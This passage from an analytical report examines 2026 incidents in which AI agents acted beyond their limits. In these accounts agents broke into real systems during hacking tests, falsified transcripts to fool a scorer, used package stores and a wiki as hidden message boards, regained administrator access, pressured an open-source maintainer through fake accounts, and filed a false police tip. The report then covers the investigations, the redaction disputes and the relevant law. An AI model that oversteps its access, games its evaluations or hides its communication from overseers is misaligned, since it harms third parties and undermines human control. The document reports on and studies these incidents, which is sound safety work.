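|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The results fit this explanation well. The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per version, in which case the true rate behind the zero could be as high as about 6%. Telling Opus 4.7 what was off limits would probably have prevented the attack, though a careful person wouldn't have needed to be told.

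Mythos 5 failed the equivalent test. It had written that its target was simulated, so evidence that the target was real should have made it more cautious. Just before it committed to publishing the package, researchers added signs that it was on the real internet. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to about 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, whether the added signs pointed to a real system, a fake one or neither. In one run it wrote that the registry looked real or was "a very complete simulation" and that it was proceeding regardless.

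Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of runs. This supports the view that some of its concern for real systems was genuine. But its stated belief that everything was simulated can't have been the main reason it carried on, because weakening that belief hardly changed its actions.

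Researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped in 90% of runs. When one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in 55% of runs, and when three turns followed, it stopped in 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also found it in the other two incidents it studied in depth. An investigator who tested the reminder only at the end would have concluded that it nearly solves the problem.

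Replays of the research model cast doubt on one of the hopeful findings from July. Researchers resampled up to ten actions from the point where the model had recognised a real company and stopped. It stopped in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions depended heavily on one another, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

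Whether the model stopped depended on the evidence. When researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never stopped. When they began its reasoning with the statement that the system was real, it always stopped, but this second result is weak evidence about the model's own judgement because the researchers had supplied the conclusion.

In a more practical test, researchers changed the research model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. During the real incident, the early Opus 4.6 had tried to end the task, failed because of a fault in the scaffolding, and tried seven more times. Anthropic hasn't resampled that case in the same depth, but a working way to end the task might well have prevented the incident.

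### From operational failure to misalignment

In September, Anthropic withdrew its July diagnosis. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing. The other is recklessness, which means continuing to pursue the task even when doing so could cause harm. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

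The July diagnosis was partly right. Anthropic still thinks that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet, and that every model was only trying to complete its task. Fixing the misconfiguration removes the trigger and prevents the same harm in the same exercises. But a model that explains away evidence could do so elsewhere, so this fix doesn't deal with the root cause.

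Interpretability added little to the case. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated, natural language autoencoders gave descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. Other descriptions mentioned "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. It regards the results as inconclusive.

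Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling, on the grounds that researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since Anthropic was relying on written reasoning when it got July's diagnosis wrong. Resampling has its own problems, but it was the only method that measured whether the stated belief affected the action.

Anthropic looked for a cause in training but found no single answer. Its models had sometimes reasoned in a similar way during training, for example justifying the use of a colleague's credit card without clear permission because the website was only a sandbox. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest action by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It may have learned from this to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. But the behaviour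 became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently.

Anthropic ran two training experiments of the type missing from the reports on the Hugging Face attack. In one, it resumed training from a midpoint version of Mythos 5, with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits and accepting failure. Graders scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the version with the extra exercises. Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training, which it did because they seemed to make the model lazy.

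As with the shutdown instruction, the improvement shows that the extra training helps, but not that leaving it out caused the incidents. The version with the extra training also used a broader set of exercises than the one Anthropic had originally left out.

In the other experiment, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary models tested never did. This is better evidence about causes, because the researchers introduced the suspected condition and the behaviour appeared. But the experiment used a different model in a much simpler setting, so it supports reward hacking only as a possible cause of what Mythos 5 did.

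### Unintended actions on live websites

On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which includes the false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's models had also run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, reached data that required a fee or a token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of their tools. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins.

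Similar actions had different explanations. According to Search Engine Journal, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Haiku 4.5 submitted another form several times, despite being told to stop before the last step, because it expected one more confirmation page. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, and many cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

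Anthropic was more cautious about motive than it had been in July. It wrote that, from the transcript, Haiku 4.5 seemed to be producing example content for the police form and not trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis might change this view. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Anthropic also warned that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from its explanations alone.

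The innocent explanation of the tip, that the model was only producing example content, is plausible. The instructions told the model not to log in or share personal information, but didn't forbid submitting forms, and the model left the name and contact fields blank. Resampling on a copy of the page could easily test this explanation. If it is right, the model should stop when the instructions say that detectives read every submission. If the model carries on, carelessness is a better explanation. Neither result would show whether the model meant to deceive anyone when it wrote that it remembered seeing a person near the scene.

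The tip also shows a limit of searching by severity. Haiku 4.5 sent it on July 18, and Anthropic found it on September 28. The police department called the delay unacceptable. A search designed to find break-ins is unlikely to flag a form filled in on a public website, because that looks like ordinary browsing.

### When a model can tell that it is in a replay

Two organisations were able to re-run another incident involving Mythos 5. AISI had given the model a capture-the-flag exercise and deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried unsuccessfully to get harmful code into a stranger's open-source project, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.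 Since nobody had misconfigured the connection, this incident also weakens the July diagnosis.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replays. When an agent's transcript becomes too long, the scaffolding replaces it with the model's own summary of its work so far. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Another model simulated the results of every action, so the replays couldn't harm anyone.

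With about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%. The shutdown dispute lacked this check on whether the model understood the situation. Mythos 5 could say what was wrong with the action and did it anyway, so an unclear situation can't be the whole explanation.

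In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes Anthropic's own replays, which started from a different point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Replays like these are better for comparing how dangerous models are from a given point than for estimating how often each would reach it. They also make one model continue from another's actions, which it might never have taken itself.

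To estimate how often the behaviour arises, both organisations built new simulated exercises. The results differ enormously.

| Model | Severe harmful action in Anthropic's simulation | Attempt to deliver harmful code to an outsider in AISI's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including creating a false identity, and the AI model running its simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates. Both simulations suggest that Mythos 5 behaves much worse than its successors, and that conclusion is far more reliable than any of the percentages.

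Even the improvement is uncertain, because newer models are better at recognising tests. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test only 2% of the time, and later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from models behaving well because they suspect a test.

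A model's suspicion that its surroundings are fake can have the opposite effect. In every run of Anthropic's simulation where a model took a severely harmful action, the model believed, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI left it out of its replays of the incident. Its behaviour there might be weak evidence of what it would do to a real person.

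Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discounting harmful actions that a model takes after writing that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing when its target was a real person.

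## What outside investigators could see, and on what terms

AISI and Anthropic could replay Mythos 5's runs because they had the transcripts and could run the model. Most outsiders who investigate an AI incident have neither. In 2026 some worked only from public web pages, while others had a desk and a laptop inside the company. The people with the most access often couldn't publish everything they found, unlike those who used only public pages.

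### Working from public traces

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found some on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that visitors can edit. Reuters reports that they counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. The agents were using the wiki as a message board to trade answers to a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

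A wiki keeps a dated history of its edits, so the researchers could work out the order of events without anyone's permission. The timeline Willison summarises begins on May 11, when agents posted test links on the practice page of another wiki. They moved to DseWiki on May 24 and used it for roughly two months. The researchers published their data, which Willison turned into a database that anyone can search. Fortune (2026) reported that, within days, other volunteers had followed the same kind of trail to 12 more websites.

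Establishing who was running the agents is much harder. An investigator can look at the network address an edit came from, the task the messages discuss, the writing style and any resemblance to known incidents, but all of these can mislead. The address may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers, and the task may come from a public benchmark that anyone can run. The style may point to a particular model, but customers all over the world use the same models.

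The timing is consistent with the wiki agents being OpenAI's, because OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the company's models had been improvising message boards since at least May. But Wijk and colleagues also mention similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the boards alone don't show which company's agents used the wiki. The researchers who studied the wiki think its agents were a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because the wiki agents had permission to use the web and the attackers had to escape from a sandbox first.

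An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident. The company would be unlikely to say this about agents it knew nothing about, so the reply makes it more likely that the agents were OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) wrote of "OpenAI's agents" on September 7, but Axios wrote more cautiously three days later of agents "believed to be OpenAI's". The number of agents is also uncertain. Axios refers to thousands, but agents are harder to count than edits because one agent can post under several names.

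Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for analysing AI behaviour, has published five such investigations on its *Incident Investigations* page, three of them by volunteers. In one case, agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, and one agent split its code across 42 web addresses. In another, agents searched five archives of historical newspapers through urlquery, a public service that scans web addresses. Transluce is careful about attribution and lists the model and operator as unknown in both cases.

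In a third case, volunteers did name the models. They report that MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5 tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and get past its checks for bots during benchmark runs, though the volunteers didn't establish that any attempt to get past the checks had worked. The names don't show who ran the models, because a model's developer needn't be the one running the benchmark. But they do let anyone give a released model the same public benchmark and see whether it goes to the same site, although different scaffolding might change the result.

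Even the victim of an attack may not be able to tell from its own records who was behind it. Hugging Face had its server logs and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's logs also contain none of the agents' reasoning, which was the main evidence of their goals.

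### What METR asked for and what it got

In July 2026 METR proposed that independent researchers lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did, and also to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. The Decoder's summary also lists the access investigators would need, which is much more than METR received at OpenAI a few weeks later.

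| Access METR proposed | Purpose | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments | Reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Learning what the records leave out | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Running every model involved | Seeing whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations | No use of the model behind about 95% of the agents |
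| Searching the training data with an AI classifier | Counting similar incidents during training | Nothing, as training was out of scope |
| Retraining without suspect data | Testing whether the data caused the behaviour | Nothing, for the same reason |

With only the first two, METR could reconstruct the attack but not establish its root cause.

Six of the seven questions METR and OpenAI agreed on resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed. Besides training, the agreement left out whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

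OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to its package store on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on July 13. These limits are sensible for a study of that attack, but they excluded the May message boards and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had no mandate to check whether a model had gained that access before June 26. They also weren't asked whether agents had used the board to attack anyone else, although OpenAI has said that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms.

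The agreement did not cover DseWiki either. Von Arx and Byrd found it using only public pages, at about the time METR published its report. Their discovery bears on whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, one of the questions the agreement had left out.

### The dispute over independence

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. It also removed some figures, some background on how the main model was trained and used, and half of one agent's name, apparently because the name revealed the size of the agent's budget. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what they flag in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR accepted free credits but no payment.

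Critics say an inquiry isn't independent if the company under investigation can edit the report, choose the period and decide whether to invite the same people next time. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say that as far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

Wijk and colleagues concede that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this worry affected judgement calls they made while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions and argue that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable.

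The critics seem to have a stronger case about the investigation's limited scope than about OpenAI's powers to redact the report. The published report contains plenty that is embarrassing to OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts, so the company doesn't appear to have used those powers to hide the worst findings. But the investigators didn't get to examine how training had produced the behaviour, so OpenAI had no findings about that to redact.

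METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary even between one evaluator and one company.

| METR's work | What it could examine | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of part of a risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Sensitive internal data and interviews with researchers | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
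| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, and redactions only in a few defined categories |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the strictest terms, but Anthropic removed nothing from it. They call their review relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had already written. Evaluators with more access see more that a company wants to keep secret, so companies are likely to remove more from the published reports of deeper investigations unless the terms limit what they can remove.

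METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Under its agreement, METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore tell what evidence is missing, but they can't examine it. METR also writes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it the kind that other researchers most need to see for themselves.

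Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is serious for anyone who thinks fast progress is dangerous, but it is difficult for outsiders to judge because it coincides with the company's commercial interest.

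Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing more of the evidence. Cotra was one of the three investigators at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity. The science of how people might lose control of AI is very young and has no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because accountants agree on how to check them. AI evaluators don't yet have such rules, so their verdicts depend on their own judgement, which readers can't assess without the evidence.

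Anthropic's newest terms address some of these complaints. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and that METR can publish on risks and incidents without prior approval. Anthropic can still remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

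These terms belong to the highest of three levels, where METR is the only evaluator. Evaluators on the middle level receive less information but can also publish without approval. On the lowest level, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that outsiders have reviewed a model unless it includes the terms they worked under.

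METR is also investigating Anthropic's hacking incidents, under a September agreement that gave it transcripts and access to staff for an initial eight weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the November study is separate from this investigation. METR doesn't seem to have published findings from the investigation by early December, so Anthropic's account of biased reasoning and recklessness is still based mostly on its own analysis, apart from AISI's work on Mythos 5.

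### What the law requires

All of METR's access came from agreements that the companies chose to sign. Several leading developers also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

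The attack on Hugging Face shows how much discretion this leaves the developer. Agents falsified transcripts to fool OpenAI's scorer during a test that nobody had designed to provoke deception, and this may meet part of the definition. Whether the deception raised the risk of catastrophe is arguable, and the developer is the first to decide. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers may never see them.

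New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Neither state law gives outside investigators the right to run a company's model or question its staff.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Of these laws, the AI Act comes closest to providing the access METR proposed. But the duties apply to models that a company has placed on the European market, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that most of the attackers ran on, so the Commission's powers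 over that model are less clear.

The difference in legal force may already affect what companies disclose. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. When the wiki story broke, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this showed that voluntary rules were not enough. The representatives' letter had no legal force, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November, which they did.

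US law enforcement agencies can compel evidence too. Hugging Face reported the attack to them, and several state attorneys general have shown interest in it. But they have to decide whether somebody broke the law, and a case can end in a settlement without anyone explaining why the agents behaved as they did. Arnold and Llerena argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems and bring in outside specialists such as METR.

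They compare this with the investigation of plane crashes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents by law, whether or not the airline wants it to, and can subpoena records and witnesses. It still depends on the companies for expertise, so the manufacturer and the airline usually join the investigation and help establish the facts, much as OpenAI's researchers helped METR, but the Board's own staff write the analysis. Courts can't admit the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight its conclusions.

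The Board also keeps some things confidential. It doesn't release cockpit voice recorder audio, and the law restricts when it can disclose trade secrets. But if it believes public safety requires it, the Board can publish a manufacturer's trade secret after hearing the manufacturer's objections. OpenAI, by contrast, had the final say over what METR could publish.

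## How this differs from computer-security response

Companies had procedures for computer break-ins long before they had AI agents, and OpenAI and Hugging Face both relied on them in July 2026. The procedures work well for finding out how an intruder got in and removing it. They work less well when the intruder is the company's own model, which the company may be using again the next day.

### The usual procedure

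*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to handling security incidents. It defines an incident as something that endangers information or computer systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies.

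Detection comes first. Software gathers logs from many machines and filters them down to what people can review, and somebody decides whether the events amount to an incident. Responders then contain it, for example by disconnecting a machine so that the intruder can't reach others. They remove what the intruder left behind, such as malicious programs and hijacked accounts, and close the weakness the intruder used. They restore clean backups or rebuild the affected systems, then monitor them. Meanwhile, they work out the sequence of events and the root cause, preserve evidence, and record where it came from.

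The previous edition, from 2012, described a time when most incidents were over within a day or two and organisations drew lessons at the end. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, so organisations should share lessons as soon as they have them. They also say that getting back to normal quickly can conflict with investigating thoroughly, and leave each organisation to decide how to balance the two.

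METR went through this procedure twice in 2026, after outsiders targeted its systems. As METR (2026) describes the first case, a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A flaw in the software, which AI had largely written, silently disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, got an agent to reveal its key to an AI company's models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its tests use huge amounts of credit and often produce odd errors. The AI company had also supplied the credits free, so there was no bill to alert anyone.

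METR stopped the server and copied its disk, replaced every password and key on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. Outside consultants checked whether the attacker had got any further. METR then tightened its rules on using personal machines, began reviewing any application that researchers put online, and added spending alerts where it could. It could do all this without knowing much about the attacker. Fixing the login was enough to keep strangers away from the agent, and METR doesn't discuss why the agent gave its key to a stranger, which would be a central question in a study of anomalous behaviour.

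### When the intruder is the company's own system

All seven incidents that Nelson and colleagues give as examples involve an attacker. An AI agent, however, often acts with access that somebody gave it. When OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in May 2026, they exploited no flaw. They used a shared login that OpenAI had given them for downloading software packages. A monitor that looks for stolen passwords or break-ins would not have detected this. The NIST definition of an incident can still cover such behaviour as a breach of policy, but only if somebody has written a rule against it.

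The closest conventional case is an employee who misuses their access, and Nelson and colleagues suggest involving human resources when that happens. Dismissing an employee removes the person responsible. But a company may be running thousands of copies of the same model, and every new task starts another, so revoking one agent's password doesn't stop the others.

Investigators of a break-in usually have to infer the intruder's intentions from their actions. When an organisation's own agent is responsible, the organisation may have a transcript that includes the agent's reasoning. This is a big advantage, even though agents can falsify such records.

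Investigators who still have the model can resample its run under slightly different conditions, but responders can't make a human attacker repeat an attack this way. The closest technique in the NIST guide is diverting an intruder into a sandbox and watching. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting the legal department first, because the intruder may break into something else in the meantime.

The guide tells responders to find underlying causes and fix them before a system goes back into use. In practice the cause is usually a weakness in the defences. METR couldn't get rid of thieves, and if this one had lost interest another would have come along, so the thief's character was irrelevant. But an organisation can change its own agent or stop using it. If it only closes the hole, the same agent will encounter the repaired system with the same tendencies and often the same task. Finding the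 root cause therefore includes finding out whether the agent would act the same way again, which investigators can't tell from a log of network traffic.

The evidence to preserve is different too. Nelson and colleagues remind responders to consider the cost of keeping the hardware and software needed to read old data. For an agent, the equivalent is everything needed to re-run it, including the exact version of the model.

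Containing a model can get in the way of studying it. METR could copy the laptop's disk and then wipe the laptop without losing anything. In its statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) writes that it deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. This kept the evidence safe but also prevented METR's investigators from re-running the attack. Investigators could reasonably ask a developer to let the model run, but only on machines with no outside connection and nothing real to attack. OpenAI's technical report allows models to be switched back on for particular purposes, under restrictions.

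### OpenAI's repair of July 5 and 6

The weekend before the attack shows what can go wrong when an organisation treats its own agents' behaviour only as a security problem. OpenAI gives the sequence of events in its technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents that are using the package store as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run needn't stop. |
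| July 4, late | Heavy activity by agents makes the package store unavailable. |
| July 5, 19:50 | Responders, having found signs of tampering, open a security incident. They go on to take the store offline, keep its storage and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| July 6, 01:16 | A rebuilt store comes online without the shared login or the pages that agents had exploited. |
| July 6, 12:56 | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store fail. |
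| July 7 | Hacking tests resume. |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again. |
| July 8, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board, writing their messages as folder names. |

As security work, the response was quick and mostly competent. Responders had a rebuilt store running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software, the same day. Responders had also discovered the agents' administrator access and removed it. Some of the agents that started work on the new store then found other ways to do what the earlier agents had done. On July 9, one of them got past OpenAI's network controls by exploiting the package software again.

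An inquiry into the agents' behaviour could have started with the messages. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI deleted them after the outage, but it had kept the old store's storage, so it presumably still had a copy. The first message, from May, was a request for a file missing from an agent's task. Anyone who read it and a sample of the later ones might well have suspected that agents turned to the store when they couldn't do their tasks as intended. Rebuilding the store did not address this, and ExploitGym still contained many tasks that no OpenAI model had solved.

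The three failed requests on July 6 also look different depending on the question. To a security team they are good news, since the new restrictions had blocked them. Someone asking about behaviour would notice that, within twelve hours of the rebuild, agents were apparently still trying to get out. (OpenAI lists the requests among the key events but doesn't describe who or what made them.)

A trial run would have been a more direct test. If 2% of agents on impossible tasks would look for a new way out, a closely watched, isolated trial with 150 agents on such tasks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.98^150). The true rate is unknown, and an agent may behave differently when there is no message from anyone else to find. Still, the trial might have taken about a day, and OpenAI could have held back the full set of tests until it was over.

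Investigators would also have had reason to ask which models were in training while the old board existed. In Willison's timeline, training of the "highly persistent" model, which had access to the store, began on June 11, a month after agents started posting messages. OpenAI's report confirms that the agents behind the new board came from a model trained during that period. Deleting the messages couldn't remove anything the model had learned from them, or from being rewarded after using them.

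Much of this is hindsight. The responders on June 27 already knew about the message board and still thought the run could go on, so more information might not have changed their minds. A test of hacking ability should produce scanning and break-ins, and people who see such alerts every week may stop being surprised by them, much as METR's staff had grown used to strange errors. OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the board or of what the agents' communication meant. In late May, one of its internal teams had also seen agents posting messages and reaching the internet.

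That is partly a familiar failure to pass information upwards. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to decide in advance when an incident should go to more senior managers, and warn that a superficial search for related signs leads people to underestimate how far an incident extends. This lends some support to the reading in the title of IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But ordinary escalation rules depend on someone recognising that a signal is serious, and a manager who heard only that agents were leaving each other notes might not have done so.

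Removing the traces of an incident is also harder with agents. On July 19, agents from a different unreleased model found decryption material and code that the earlier agents had left in a part of the package store that anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again. Security teams normally look for hidden programs that let an intruder back in, but here the leftover material was enough, because any agent that found it could understand and use it. By the next day, responders had closed 311 folders, or repositories, used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

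### What Hugging Face could do as the victim

Hugging Face had a more conventional problem, because the agents came from outside. They got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine meant only to process data, and over a weekend they spread from there to several internal clusters of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system in which language models sort security alerts and look for connections between them. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a post in a personal newsletter, adds that the system made the connection but failed to alert the staff on call. The company's list of fixes is consistent with that, since it includes making sure a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

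Hugging Face then used analysis agents to make sense of its log of the attackers' actions. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from activity that looked like a decoy. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It doesn't explain how it checked the agents' work, and analysis agents made a fair number of mistakes in METR's later inquiry, so a few of the details may be less certain than they sound. Engineers can directly confirm the major actions, such as stealing a key or creating an administrator account, from the traces they leave.

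Hugging Face first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the work because asking a model to analyse thousands of attack commands looks much like asking for help with an attack. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the log from going to another company. It now advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need one. OpenAI lifted similar filters for METR's investigators, but a victim in the middle of an attack can't count on that. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access under its programme for trusted security work.

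Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses in its data processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It didn't need to know whose model had attacked it or why to take these steps, and it learned both only after OpenAI came forward. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its later explanation that the whole intrusion was, from the agent's point of view, "an attempt to cheat the evaluation".

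Conventional evidence finally connected the two companies' investigations. On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about Hugging Face passwords that OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack, and it had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own records.

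OpenAI had the explanation all along, because its transcripts recorded agents breaking into Hugging Face. If its staff had searched them for signs of the break-in when Hugging Face announced it on July 16, they would probably have identified the attackers that day and stopped the tests before the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Any company that runs agents with hacking skills now has a reason to search its own transcripts when it reads about an unexplained attack.

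### Guidance written for AI incidents

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) came out on July 27, within a week of OpenAI's admission, and is aimed at heads of security. One of its writers describes it in a post for SANS, a security training organisation. It recommends giving every agent a named human owner, authorising somebody in advance to shut agents down, and tuning detection for agents, which act in parallel and in bursts. The first two would have helped at OpenAI on June 27, when the decision to let the run continue fell to whoever was on call.

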